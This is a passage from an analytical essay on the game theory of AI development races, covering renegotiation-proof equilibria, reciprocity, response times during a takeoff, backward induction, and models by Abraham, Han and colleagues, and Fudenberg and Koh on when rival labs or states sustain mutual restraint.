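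Farrell and Maskin therefore ask which equilibria would survive renegotiation. Their weaker test rules out any equilibrium that could leave the players on one course when both would prefer another that it prescribes in other circumstances. Restraint backed by the threat of permanent retaliation fails this test, because after a breach both players would rather return to restraint. A permanent race passes because it prescribes racing in all circumstances. *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games* notes that a permanent race may still fail their stronger test, which lets the players compare it with other equilibria.

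Restraint in a prisoner's dilemma can survive renegotiation if the punishment favours the victim. The offender holds back while the victim presses ahead, and then both return to restraint. The victim gets T during the punishment, which is more than R, so it has no reason to end the punishment early. The offender accepts because refusing would only start the punishment again. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, one round of punishment deters a breach if the discount factor is at least 2/3. In *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium* (1989), a short reply, Farrell and Maskin credit the economist Eric van Damme with observations of this kind about the prisoner's dilemma and offer a general theorem.

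The solution doesn't carry over to every game. Farrell and Maskin describe a variant of rock-paper-scissors in which renegotiation destroys all cooperation. When two firms compete on price, they can sustain efficient collusion only if each gets at least nearly a third of the profits. But Evans and Maskin (1989), in *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games*, show that in almost all two-player games, patient enough players have some efficient equilibrium that passes the weaker test. Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019) found a mistake in one of Farrell and Maskin's proofs and fixed it by making the conditions slightly stricter.

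In an AI race, penance has an advantage that the standard theory leaves out, which is that the offender's lead shrinks if it pauses while the victim catches up. If both sides answer a breach by racing, the offender keeps whatever lead the breach gave it. But penance requires that the victim benefit from pressing ahead alone. In a stag hunt it wouldn't, so the offender would have to compensate it in some other form, such as chips or technical results. A government also seems unlikely to pause its most important technology project as an admission of fault, at least if it had denied the breach.

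### Milder punishments, smaller steps and other issues

Players can also retaliate for a fixed number of rounds, then both return to restraint. Shorter punishments leave less to renegotiate but deter less. The table gives the lowest discount factor at which each response deters a breach when R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0.

| Response to a breach | T = 5 | T = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Both race forever | 0.50 | 0.89 |
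| Both race for two rounds | 0.62 | Never enough |
| Tit for tat | 0.67 | Never enough |
| Offender holds back alone for one round | 0.67 | Never enough |

The punishment has to last much longer for the larger prize. At a discount factor of 0.9, outweighing a single breach takes 28 rounds of mutual racing, or ten rounds in which only the offender holds back. Mild and forgiving responses suit small violations, such as a skipped test or a late report, but they do not deter an attempt to win outright.

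Another approach is to start small and raise the stakes over time. If each round matters 20% more than the one before, the discount factor needed to sustain cooperation falls from 0.5 to 0.42. Low stakes alone don't make a breach less tempting, because multiplying every payoff by the same number doesn't change this threshold. Starting small also limits what a player loses by trusting the wrong rival.

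Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a related process for games played only once, and compare it to nuclear disarmament. The players take turns giving up options, and each confirms that the other has taken its step before taking the next. The steps have to be arranged so that nobody ever gains by stopping, which isn't always possible. Two governments might begin by notifying each other of large training runs, and accept limits on those runs only after the notices had proved accurate. In a takeoff, the reward for a breach may grow faster than everything else, which would make the later steps the hardest to sustain.

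Players can also link AI to their other dealings. Suppose that after a breach the offender loses a further L points in every later round because it is cut off from trade or chips. The threshold falls to (T − R)/(T − P + L). With a prize of 20 and an L of 10, it drops from 0.89 to 0.59. This is probably the most promising remedy between states, which can withhold a lot from each other. But cutting off trade, like racing, also hurts the side that does it, and that side will be under pressure to end the punishment.

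### Axelrod's tournaments

Much of the popular confidence in reciprocity comes from computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. Entrants submitted strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and Axelrod paired every strategy with every other. *The Evolution of Cooperation* recounts that the simplest entry, tit for tat, won. It won again in a second, larger tournament, whose entrants all knew the result of the first. Axelrod attributed the success of the better strategies to the fact that they didn't defect first, retaliated when provoked, forgave afterwards, and were easy to understand.

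The tournaments showed that a rule that never tries to exploit anyone can do very well against many kinds of rivals. They did not show that it is the best rule, because its success depended on which other strategies people entered. *Types of evolutionary stability and the problem of cooperation* (Bendor and Swistak, 1995) reports conflicting claims about whether a population of players using such a rule could resist invasion by other strategies.

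Two features of the contest also make it a poor guide to a takeoff. Games in the first tournament lasted 200 moves, so later moves mattered a great deal. And Axelrod ranked the entries by total points, whereas a lab may mainly want to finish ahead of a particular rival. Tit for tat never scores more than the player it faces. It won by doing fairly well with everyone while more aggressive strategies hurt one another.

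### A repeated race that AGI ends

In the second half of their RAND report, Abraham and colleagues extend their one-round model to repeated rounds. The two countries choose a pace in each round until one of them develops AGI, which ends the game. The probability that AGI doesn't arrive in a given round, p, replaces the discount factor. When AGI arrives, the payoffs are the same as in the one-round model. Until then, each country earns an interim return from ordinary AI progress: C if both keep to the baseline, D if both accelerate, and F for a country that accelerates alone.

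If each country has to choose one pace and stick to it, mutual restraint in a prisoner's dilemma requires C to be larger than F. Ordinary progress would have to pay better at the slower pace than it does for a country that accelerates alone. This is a lot to ask. Things improve when the countries can respond to each other. Under permanent retaliation, the report's condition for restraint can be rearranged as

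c + [p/(1 − p)](C − D) > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B) + p(F − D).

The left side is what a country loses by breaching. It gives up the better interim returns from mutual restraint and faces the danger c, because a permanent race means AGI will eventually arrive by the dangerous route. The right side is what the country gains. Moving faster than the rival helps only if AGI arrives in that same round, since the rival accelerates afterwards. If AGI doesn't arrive, the country still gets one round of the higher interim return.

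The earlier example had A at 100, B at 40, x at 0.3 and c at 5, which made a single round a prisoner's dilemma. If we add interim returns of 3 for C, 1 for D and 5 for F, restraint is sustainable when the chance of AGI in each round is below 44%. If the advantage of being first is ten times as large, that chance has to be below 13%.

Abraham and colleagues emphasise that when AGI is unlikely in any one round, restraint is stable as long as C exceeds D. But their inequality implies that restraint is sustainable even if all the interim returns are zero, as long as c is greater than (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B). In the example, this condition holds when the chance of AGI is below 42% per round. Fear of ending up in a dangerous race can therefore sustain restraint by itself, provided that each country expects several chances to respond before AGI arrives.

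The length of a round therefore matters a great deal. A 50% chance of AGI within a year is too high for restraint to be rational if the countries can respond only once a year. If they can respond every month, the same forecast gives a chance of about 6% per round, which is well below the limit. With an advantage ten times as large, the limit falls to about 4% per round, so even monthly responses are too slow.

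The model is probably too favourable to restraint because AGI is equally likely to arrive in it whether or not the countries race. Racing affects who gets there first and how dangerous the result is, but not how soon. If racing brought AGI closer, a breach would be more likely to succeed before the rival could respond. The model also has the weakness that Farrell and Maskin identified, since both countries would want to call off the permanent race that is supposed to deter them. It also relies on each country seeing what the other did, a condition that Abraham and colleagues say any punishment depends on.

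### Reputation with third parties

A lab that breaks its word to a rival also gives everyone else who deals with it a reason to doubt its promises. A government may decide that voluntary commitments are worthless and impose rules. Researchers who joined because of the lab's safety promises may leave, and customers with sensitive data may go elsewhere. Other labs, including some that the breach didn't harm, may refuse to share information about dangers. Each of these losses adds to L in the formula for linked issues and so lowers the threshold.

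Punishment by third parties also avoids part of the renegotiation problem, because even a victim willing to forgive a breach can't do so on behalf of an engineer who has already resigned over it. Third parties may also lose little by punishing. A customer can move to an equally good supplier, for example, whereas a rival lab that retaliates by racing takes on extra risk.

How well this works depends on what each player learns. In *Cooperation in Large Societies*, a survey of models with many players, Wolitzky (2022) stresses who deals with whom, what they know, and how they can reward or punish one another. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a model by Moon and Conitzer in which news of a breach spreads through a network, so players may turn against someone who cheated another player, which makes cheating less attractive. But in experiments with the model, a gradual change in conditions could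 suddenly reduce the group able to cooperate from everyone to no one. If the network of AI labs behaved in the same way, years of good conduct would be weak evidence that restraint would last.

Third parties may also take the offender's side. Investors might reward a lab for pressing ahead, and customers might prefer the better model even if the lab broke an agreement to build it. A government that wants its own companies to win could regard a broken promise to a foreign rival as a service to the country. L is then negative, and the audience makes a breach more tempting.

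## Does a fast takeoff leave enough rounds for reciprocity?

Retaliation takes time because a lab has to learn of a breach, decide how to respond, and then do something that affects its rival. The number of rounds is roughly the length of the takeoff divided by this response time. A one-year takeoff has twelve rounds if rivals take a month to respond to each other, but only two if they take six months.

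### How fast must rivals respond?

Suppose, for illustration, that a takeoff has a 1-in-12 chance of ending each month, and so lasts a year on average. Suppose also that the players discount the future only because the takeoff may end before the next round. If they need m months to respond to a breach, their discount factor is (11/12)^m. If the monthly chance is instead 1 in 3, the takeoff lasts three months on average and the discount factor is (2/3)^m. The table gives the longest response time at which the threat of permanent retaliation still deters a breach, using the earlier payoffs of 3 for mutual restraint and 1 for mutual racing.

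| Payoff from a breach | Discount factor needed | Longest response time, 1-in-12 chance | Longest response time, 1-in-3 chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | 8 months | 1.7 months |
| 10 | 0.78 | 2.9 months | 19 days |
| 20 | 0.89 | 1.3 months | 8 days |
| 40 | 0.95 | 18 days | 4 days |

A government that needs three months to respond has a discount factor of 0.77 in the longer takeoff and 0.30 in the shorter one. It can deter a breach worth 5 in the longer takeoff, though not quite one worth 10, and can deter neither in the shorter one.

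Equivalently, restraint holds if the expected number of rounds, counting the present one, is at least (T − P)/(R − P). This threshold is 2 rounds when a breach is worth 5, 9.5 when it is worth 20, and 19.5 when it is worth 40. The number of rounds needed grows almost in proportion to the value of a breach, so no single number is enough for every race.

The political scientist James Fearon derived an equivalent condition for agreements between states in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998). In his model, a state that breaks an agreement profits until the other state detects the breach and responds. Whether the agreement holds depends on the discount rate multiplied by the length of this delay. If a takeoff goes twice as fast, rivals therefore have to respond twice as fast to sustain the same agreement.

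Fearon also shows that unequal agreements are harder to enforce between equally powerful states, because the side with the worse terms is more tempted to break them. Suppose mutual restraint gives one lab 4 and the other 2, instead of 3 each. The worse-off lab then needs a discount factor of 0.75 to keep cooperating, and the longest response time that still sustains cooperation in the year-long takeoff drops from 8 months to 3.3. A leader and a laggard would probably want an unequal agreement, which is harder to sustain in a fast takeoff.

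AI could shorten some of the delay, for example by helping inspectors search records of chip use. It is less clear that AI would make a cabinet or a company's board decide faster. If research speeds up tenfold and political decisions only twofold, there will be fewer rounds during a takeoff than there would have been for the same amount of progress before.

### The problem of a known last round

Suppose everyone knows that a takeoff will last exactly ten rounds, each of them a prisoner's dilemma. In the tenth round, neither lab has later rounds to consider, so both breach. Since both will breach in the tenth round whatever happens in the ninth, they have no reason to cooperate in the ninth either. This reasoning, called backward induction, extends to the first round, and it works just as well for a thousand rounds. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated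 Prisoners' Dilemma*, call the result disturbing because people in experiments commonly cooperate for some time in such games and earn more than the theory predicts.

Backward induction works only if both players can identify the last round in advance. If the takeoff always has the same 1-in-12 chance of ending in the coming month, they can never do so. According to *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma When the Number of Stages Is Not Commonly Known*, even a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds makes cooperation possible. (Something is common knowledge if both players know it, both know that both know it, and so on.) Fearon cites the fragility of backward induction as a reason to give little weight to last-round effects in ordinary diplomacy.

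An uncertain end doesn't guarantee cooperation, though. *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games* (Benoît and Krishna, 1998) gives an example of a prisoner's dilemma that never has to end, but in which the chance of another round declines towards one half. Mutual restraint is worth 2 to each player and mutual breach 0. If breaching against a restrained rival is worth 4, cooperation is possible when the chance declines slowly enough. If it is worth 5, the players breach in every round, however slow the decline. Cooperation then requires at least a 0.6 chance of another round, and the players know that the chance will eventually fall below 0.6 for good. Cooperation is impossible after that point, so by backward induction it is impossible in every earlier round too.

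A takeoff could easily follow this pattern, since the chance that somebody wins outright presumably rises as AI systems become more capable. If two labs need two months to respond, and the monthly chance that their dealings end rises from 1 in 12 to 1 in 3, their discount factor drops from 0.84 to 0.44, which is too low to sustain cooperation even for a prize of 5. If both labs know when it will drop below the threshold, their cooperation may unravel long before anyone is close to winning. Uncertainty about that date would help, for the same reason that uncertainty about the last round does.

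Bernheim and Dasgupta (1995), in *Repeated Games with Asymptotically Finite Horizons*, study games in which the discount factor falls to zero. This rules out cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma with only two choices. For an important class of other games, they give the exact condition on the discount factor's decline under which players can still do something other than repeat the one-round equilibrium. This may matter for labs because restraint comes in degrees. Two labs could ask less and less of each other as the end approached, instead of keeping a demanding agreement until it collapsed.

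### Doubt about what the rival is like

Kreps and colleagues show that cooperation can also be sustained in a game with a known last round if the players are unsure of each other's motives. Suppose lab B thinks there is a small chance that lab A always plays tit for tat, perhaps because A's leaders believe in reciprocity. Even a purely self-interested A then has a reason to play tit for tat, because its first unprovoked breach would reveal its self-interest to B and end cooperation. B also has a reason to cooperate as long as A does.

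Kreps and colleagues prove an upper limit on the number of rounds in which either side breaches. The limit depends on the payoffs and on B's initial doubt, but not on the length of the game. Nearly every round of a very long game is therefore cooperative, but the result is much less reassuring for a short game. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and a 10% chance that A is a committed reciprocator, their proof guarantees that A will play tit for tat while more than 62 rounds remain, but not after that. They stress that their limits are loose. In one example, the proof rules out breaches only while more than ten rounds remain, although breaches should occur only in the last round.

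A three-round game better shows what cooperation requires in a short takeoff. In its simplest cooperative equilibrium, both labs hold back in the first round. If A is self-interested, it breaches in the second round while B still holds back, and both breach in the third. With the same payoffs, B accepts this only if it thinks A is at least two-thirds likely to be committed to tit-for-tat. If the probability is lower, B does better to breach in the first round, hold back in the second to win back a tit-for-tat player, and breach again in the third. Cooperation therefore requires a lot of initial trust in a short takeoff, though very little can be enough in a long one.

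The doubt can also be about what B knows. Even if B knows that A is self-interested, A still has a reason to pretend otherwise as long as it isn't sure that B knows, and B has a reason to act as if it believes A.

In another version of the model, each player thinks the other might prefer mutual restraint to exploiting a restrained rival, as a player in a stag hunt does. This seems closer to the situation of AI labs, which disagree about the danger and can't be sure how much their rivals fear it. Kreps and colleagues find an equilibrium in which both players cooperate until the last few rounds, but racing from the start is also an equilibrium. Cooperation requires uncertainty on both sides, because if it is common knowledge that one player would exploit the other's restraint, both race in every round.

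Some experimental evidence supports the idea that reputation explains cooperation in games with a fixed end. Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the reputation model directly and found that it seemed to predict behaviour well. The model's implications for a very large prize are less clear. Its main proof assumes that two players do better by both holding back than by taking turns exploiting each other. That is false when a breach is worth 20, though Kreps and colleagues say that much of their analysis can be adapted.

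### When the last round is a stag hunt

A known last round is also less of a problem if that round has more than one equilibrium. The players can agree to finish with the better equilibrium if everyone has kept the agreement and with the worse one otherwise. *Finitely Repeated Games* (Benoit and Krishna, 1985) proves that under weak conditions, players in a long enough game with a fixed end can sustain, on average, almost any outcome that gives each of them more than the minimum the others could force on it. The prisoner's dilemma doesn't meet these conditions, because its only equilibrium is mutual breach.

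Suppose two labs play the earlier prisoner's dilemma once and then the earlier stag hunt once. They plan to hold back in the stag hunt only if both held back in the prisoner's dilemma. A lab that breaches in the first round gains 2 by getting 5 instead of 3, but loses 4 in the second round by getting 1 instead of 5. If the labs give the second round at least half the weight of the first, they hold back in both.

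Benoît and Krishna (1998) build a general theory on this idea. They treat every repeated game as a finite game followed by an "end-game" and show that a wide range of outcomes is possible if the end-game holds a large enough threat for each player. Smith (1995), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Perfect Finite Horizon Folk Theorem*, found the exact requirement for games with a fixed end. Not every player needs something to lose in the final round, because the players who do have something to lose can be made to reward or punish the others in earlier rounds.

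In a takeoff, labs might face months of small prisoner's dilemmas about testing and release dates, then have to decide whether to build a system that might be impossible to control. If every lab considers that last step too dangerous to take alone, the final decision is a stag hunt, and the threat of a breakdown in cooperation at that stage could keep the labs cooperating in earlier rounds. If one lab thinks it can take the step safely, the last round is a prisoner's dilemma for that lab, and the others have nothing left to threaten it with.

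The threat also has the weakness that Farrell and Maskin identified in permanent retaliation, because both labs would still prefer the good ending after an early breach.

### Could anyone see the last round coming?

The last round of an AI race is more likely to come when one side gains a decisive strategic advantage than on a set date. How much this harms earlier cooperation depends on who can foresee it.

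If nobody can tell which round will be the last, every round carries some chance of being the last, and the calculations in the table apply. If everybody can tell, backward induction threatens the whole agreement. The most dangerous case is probably the one in which only the leader can tell. A leading lab knows how good its unreleased models are and how much they speed up its own research, while its rivals have to guess. Suppose the rivals think the race has a 1-in-12 chance of ending each month, but the leader has private evidence that the chance is 1 in 3. With a response time of two months, the rivals overestimate the leader's incentive to cooperate because they think its discount factor is 0.84 when it is actually 0.44.

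The leader doesn't have to be certain that a breach will end the game to attempt one. At a discount factor of 0.9, permanent restraint is worth 30, and a breach that fails to end the game is worth 14 (5 now and 1 in every later round). If a successful breach is worth 100, the leader should attempt it when it thinks the chance of success is above about 19%. Doubling the value of success lowers that threshold to about 9%.

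Still, the chance of success would be very hard to judge. Nobody has ever gained a decisive advantage through AI, so there is no record of how large a lead is needed. That would depend on the rivals' nuclear forces and cyberattacks, how quickly the leader could turn better software into weapons or industry, and whether it could control its own systems. A leader that recognised this uncertainty might hold back, because a failed attempt would leave it facing rivals who no longer trusted it. But a leader could just as easily be overconfident and break the agreement because it wrongly believed it was in the last round.

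The argument from repeated dealings thus requires that labs and governments see each other's conduct clearly without knowing when the last round will come. An inspection system might make both easier to see, because a report that one lab's models had begun to improve much faster than anyone else's would also be a sign that the last round was near.

### Rising stakes and hard bargaining

In the table's year-long takeoff, the longest response time that can sustain cooperation shrinks from 8 months to 18 days as the payoff from a breach rises from 5 to 40. Labs that can respond to a breach within three months could sustain an agreement at first, but it would stop being self-enforcing when the payoff reached about 9.7. As the payoff rose further, they would have to respond faster and faster to keep the agreement going.

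Cooperation is easier to sustain if the value of future rounds also grows. If every payoff rose by about 9% a month, this would offset a 1-in-12 monthly chance that the game ends, and even slow retaliation would deter a breach. Ordinary revenue from AI might grow like this during a takeoff, and so might the value of being alive at the end of it. Cooperation therefore depends heavily on whether the prize for winning outright grows faster than the benefits everyone can expect from continued restraint.

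A long future can also delay cooperation. States have to choose an agreement before they can enforce it, and Fearon's main point is that the prospect of long cooperation makes them bargain harder over the terms. He models this as a war of attrition between two states that would accept either of two agreements but disagree about which is better. Each holds out, at some loss to itself, until one gives in. The longer they expect the agreement to last, the more the better terms are worth and the less further delay matters. As the discount rate approaches zero, the expected delay grows without limit.

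In one of Fearon's examples, the better terms are worth 20% more than the worse ones, and both states discount the future by 10% a year. In the least efficient equilibrium, they agree within a year about 63% of the time, and the expected delay is one year. If the discounting comes instead from a takeoff with a 1-in-12 chance of ending each month, the same formula gives an expected delay of about five weeks, because bargainers with a shorter horizon hold out for less time.

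A five-week delay isn't much comfort, because it is about a tenth of a takeoff that lasts a year on average, just as one year is a tenth of the ten-year horizon that a 10% discount rate implies. In this equilibrium, bargaining takes up the same share of the available time whatever the horizon, and that share depends on how much the sides disagree and how much they lose by going without an agreement. If each side lost a tenth as much as in the example, the expected delay would be as long as the expected takeoff. States in the model can also concede at any instant, whereas real negotiators have to consult ministries and draft texts. Labs and governments would save time by settling the terms in advance, but before a takeoff they would also have the most reason to hold out for better ones.

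Fearon also concludes that states have no reason to bargain seriously if they expect an agreement to be unenforceable. They talk about monitoring, sign something vague, or don't negotiate at all. A lack of serious negotiation over AI could therefore mean that governments don't want restraint, or that they want it but think it couldn't be enforced in the time available.

### A race with many rounds

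*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which the key variable is length. Two developers need W rounds of work to reach "AI supremacy" in some field, and in each round they play safe or unsafe. Playing safe lowers a developer's payoff by c and advances the work at speed 1. Playing unsafe avoids that loss and advances the work at a higher speed, s, so a developer who always plays unsafe finishes in W/s rounds. Each round yields a benefit b, which the developers divide in proportion to their speed. The first to finish wins a much larger prize, B, which they split if they tie.

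A developer that plays unsafe takes two risks. Others may find out, in which case it earns nothing that round, or a disaster may make it lose everything it has earned. The probability of disaster is p if the developer always plays unsafe, and proportionally lower if it does so only some of the time.

The paper's examples usually set b at 4, c at 1 and s at 1.5. If nobody detects unsafe play, the player on the left gets the following payoffs in a single round, before any disaster or final prize.

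| | Rival: safe | Rival: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

Both players earn more if both are unsafe than if both are safe, so this isn't a prisoner's dilemma. Only the risk of disaster or of being found out gives them a reason to prefer mutual safety.

Han and colleagues compare three strategies: always safe, always unsafe, and a conditional strategy, tit for tat. They simulate a population of 100 players who tend to copy whoever is doing better, and record which strategies become common.

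When supremacy is near, the prize matters far more than the benefits along the way. Two unsafe players split the prize and, if they survive, get it s times as fast as two safe players. If p is the risk of disaster from unsafe play, both would be better off safe when 1/2 > (1 − p)s/2, or p > 1 − 1/s. But safe play spreads through the population only when p > 1 − 1/(3s). The 3 appears because an unsafe player wins the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one, three times as much in total as a safe player, who wins half against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. At s = 1.5, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between them, everyone would gain from mutual safety, but unsafe play takes over.

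Reciprocity does not change these limits. A conditional player starts copying its unsafe rival in the second round, but by then it is behind, and stays behind until the rival wins the prize. The paper's conclusion that retaliation fails in a short race depends on its assumption that even the smallest lead wins everything.

When supremacy is distant, the benefits of each round matter more than the final prize, and reciprocity becomes very useful. In an extremely long race where outsiders don't detect unsafe play, with the payoffs above, the risk of disaster must exceed 64% for unconditional safety to beat unsafe play, but only 25% for the conditional strategy to do so. If outsiders are very likely to discover unsafe play, however, unconditional safety does better than the conditional strategy.

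What counts as near or distant depends on the size of the prize. In the main examples, the prize B is 10,000. Over a race of 2,500 rounds, that averages 4 per round, the same as the ordinary benefit, so a race of 100 rounds counts as very short. The number of rounds needed also grows with the prize in the simpler calculation from permanent retaliation.

The model may understate the prospects for cooperation because it lets the slightest lead decide the whole prize. But it also treats every step of development as a chance to respond, which overstates those prospects, since a lab might take hundreds of research steps before its rivals learned of the first. Populations of 100 imitators also have little in common with a handful of labs that plan ahead. Han and colleagues find that when a short race has more than two developers, unsafe play wins against everyone's interest over a wider range of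 risks, because it takes only one unsafe player to win.

They find that regulators should sometimes encourage risk-taking in distant races when the probability of disaster is low, because the developers would otherwise be more cautious than is good for them. But they measure social welfare by the developers' average payoff. A disaster in a takeoff would also harm people outside the race, who might prefer the extra caution.

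### How many rounds does the current pace imply?

There is no direct evidence on how long a takeoff would last. The *AI 2027* scenario describes one that takes less than a year, but it is one forecast among many. More is known about how quickly developers overtake one another. *The Epoch Brief* (2026), a newsletter from the research institute Epoch AI, reports how long models have led the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months.

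The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, a news report on the same data, adds that the lead has changed 17 times since February 2024 and that the median model stayed on top for about seven weeks. The 17 changes include any in which a lab replaced its own leading model, so a lab's lead can last much longer than a model's.

The United States and China are further apart. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months.

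If rivals respond as often as new leading models come out, a round lasts about seven weeks. If each country can respond only by catching up with the frontier, a round between the United States and China lasts about seven months. The table shows how many rounds fit into takeoffs of different lengths, with a monthly response for comparison.

| Response time | 3-month takeoff | 1-year takeoff | 2-year takeoff |
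|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 3 | 12 | 24 |
| Seven weeks | 1.9 | 7.4 | 15 |
| Seven months | 0.4 | 1.7 | 3.4 |

Permanent retaliation needs an average of 2 rounds to deter a breach worth 5, and 9.5 to deter one worth 20. At seven weeks a round, a three-month takeoff is roughly at the limit for deterring the smaller breach, a one-year takeoff is long enough to deter the smaller but not the larger, and a two-year takeoff is long enough to deter both. If China's only response were to catch up, it would have barely one chance to respond in a one-year takeoff and none in a three-month one. It could respond much sooner by other means, such as restricting trade, so the number of rounds between states depends heavily on which responses they have ready.

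The figures for labs are probably generous. When a lab releases a better model, rivals can learn how capable it is, but not whether the lab cut corners to build it. They also learn this late, because the lab has usually had the model for some time. A lab whose models are speeding up its own research has a reason to stop releasing the best of them, which would make the rounds longer when they needed to be shorter.

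Short leads are a better sign for the other conditions. A lab that loses first place every few months still has to deal with its rivals, and they can still hurt it. But the same delay now covers more progress. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 a year afterwards. A seven-month lag equaled less than 5 points at the old pace and equals almost 9 at the new one, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 in Epoch AI's table of models. If AI made a leader's research ten times faster and its rivals' no faster, the leader would gain those 9 points in about three weeks.

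## When does a shared danger lead rivals to slow down together?

Rivals need fewer threats to keep an agreement if the danger itself gives each of them a reason to slow down. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two firms that care only about profit would develop AI at a safe pace without a government forcing them to. They wrote the paper in September 2026, after Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on the industry to "pace the frontier", meaning to advance capabilities slowly enough for safety research and institutions to catch up. Their answer depends on how the danger compares with the extra profit growth a firm gets by hurrying.

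### The model

Each firm chooses a development speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any time. A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do.

There is no danger as long as the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard, or chance of disaster per unit of time, depends only on how far the more capable firm is above the threshold, so it continues during a pause until safety catches up. Pacing means moving along the threshold at speed g.

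Four more quantities matter.

- α is the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability.
- β is the rate at which its profit shrinks as its rival's capability grows. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more if they advance together.
- r is the discount rate, so a higher r means less patience.
- The effective hazard, h, is the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth exactly as much as it is under the true hazard, which may rise as the firms pull away from safety.

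Suppose α is 2, β is 1, r is 3, g is 0.5, the hazard above the threshold is constant, and time is measured in years. Both firms' profits then grow 2.7-fold in a year when both race and 1.6-fold when both pace. Profits a month away are worth 22% less than profits now. This discount is between the 8% and 33% monthly chances of ending in the previous section's two takeoffs.

If two equally capable firms pace forever, each firm's future is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)) = 1/2.5 = 0.40 years of current profit. If both race forever, it is worth 1/(r − (α − β) + h) = 1/(2 + h) years.

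| Hazard | Chance of disaster in a year of racing | Value of racing | Value of pacing | Possible equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 26% | 0.435 | 0.40 | Racing |
| 0.6 | 45% | 0.385 | 0.40 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.9 | 59% | 0.345 | 0.40 | Racing or pacing |
| 1.2 | 70% | 0.313 | 0.40 | Pacing |

### Three regimes

The lower cutoff is (1 − g)(α − β), or 0.5 in the example. This is how much faster both firms' profits grow when they both race than when they both pace. If the hazard is below this cutoff, mutual racing is worth more than mutual pacing, and no promise can keep the firms pacing permanently. A firm that starts level with its rival and races gets at least the value of mutual racing whatever the rival does, because the rival can't go any faster.

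The upper cutoff is (1 − g)α, or 1.0 in the example. This is the growth a firm gives up by slowing down alone while its rival keeps racing. It is higher than the lower cutoff because a firm that slows down alone loses some profit that it would keep if its rival slowed down too. Above the upper cutoff, a leading firm would slow down for a while even if it were certain that its rival wouldn't, so permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium. Between the cutoffs, racing and pacing are both equilibria.

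In the example, the firms won't pace unless racing carries at least a 39% chance of disaster within a year. That figure depends on the invented values of α and β, and would fall to about 10% if both were a fifth as large. It also depends on the assumption that a disaster costs a firm only its profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted the losses to society.

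### Why one firm cannot slow down alone

At a hazard of 0.9, both firms would be better off if they both slowed down. But if they are level and only one slows down, that firm loses profit and the danger stays the same, because the faster firm determines it.

A firm that is slightly ahead can reduce the danger, but only until its rival catches up. In Fudenberg and Koh's illustration, the leader is on the threshold with a capability of 0.20, and the follower has 0.10. If the leader paces, the follower catches up in about ten weeks. Racing from the start is worth 0.3448 to the leader, while pacing until the follower catches up and then racing is worth 0.3396, so the leader does better by racing. If the follower instead joined in pacing once it caught up, pacing would be worth about 0.370 to the leader under their formula.

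The possible gain is therefore almost five times the possible loss, so the leader should slow down if it thinks the follower is more than 17% likely to join it. The threshold is this low because, in the model, the leader sees at once whether the follower has joined and can immediately resume racing if it hasn't.

AI executives have described something like this middle regime. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. He answered "I think so", and Amodei said he would prefer that as well (Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin*, 2026). According to Lawfare, no lab paused because none could be confident that the others would follow.

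*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to deploy AGI in which a catastrophe would hurt the winner and the loser equally. The catastrophe then cancels out of each player's decision, and both race however large it is. The same happens to a firm that is level with its rival in Fudenberg and Koh's model, if the rival will race no matter what. But if the rival's choice depends on the firm's, the catastrophe does affect the firm's decision, because slowing down can then change the chance of disaster. So a larger shared danger helps only if each side believes that the other will respond to what it does.

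A commitment is one way to create that belief. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one company can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, according to UChicago News in *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. In Fudenberg and Koh's racing equilibrium, a commitment by one firm would achieve nothing, because its rival races regardless. To work, the commitment would have to persuade the firms to expect the other equilibrium.

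### Why the leader lets the follower catch up

In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind always races. The leader's capability determines the hazard, so the follower can raise its profits by racing without adding danger. The leader can race above the threshold and keep its lead for as long as its luck lasts, or it can stay at the threshold until its rival catches up, after which the two pace together.

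If the hazard is above the upper cutoff, the leader waits whatever the size of its lead. Below that cutoff, it waits only if its lead is small enough. At a hazard of 0.9, a leader on the threshold waits if it earns up to about 2.4 times as much as the follower. With a larger lead, it races forever because the benefits of mutual pacing are too distant. At a hazard of 0.6, the leader waits only if it earns at most 14% more than the follower.

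Armstrong and colleagues found the opposite in their one-round race, where a bigger lead makes the leader more careful. In their model only winning matters, so a team can spend its surplus lead on safety without losing anything. In Fudenberg and Koh's model every bit of lead earns money, so a team that gives up some of its lead loses income. A leading lab that expects to win outright is closer to Armstrong's case, while one that sells its AI models in a continuing market is closer to Fudenberg and Koh's.

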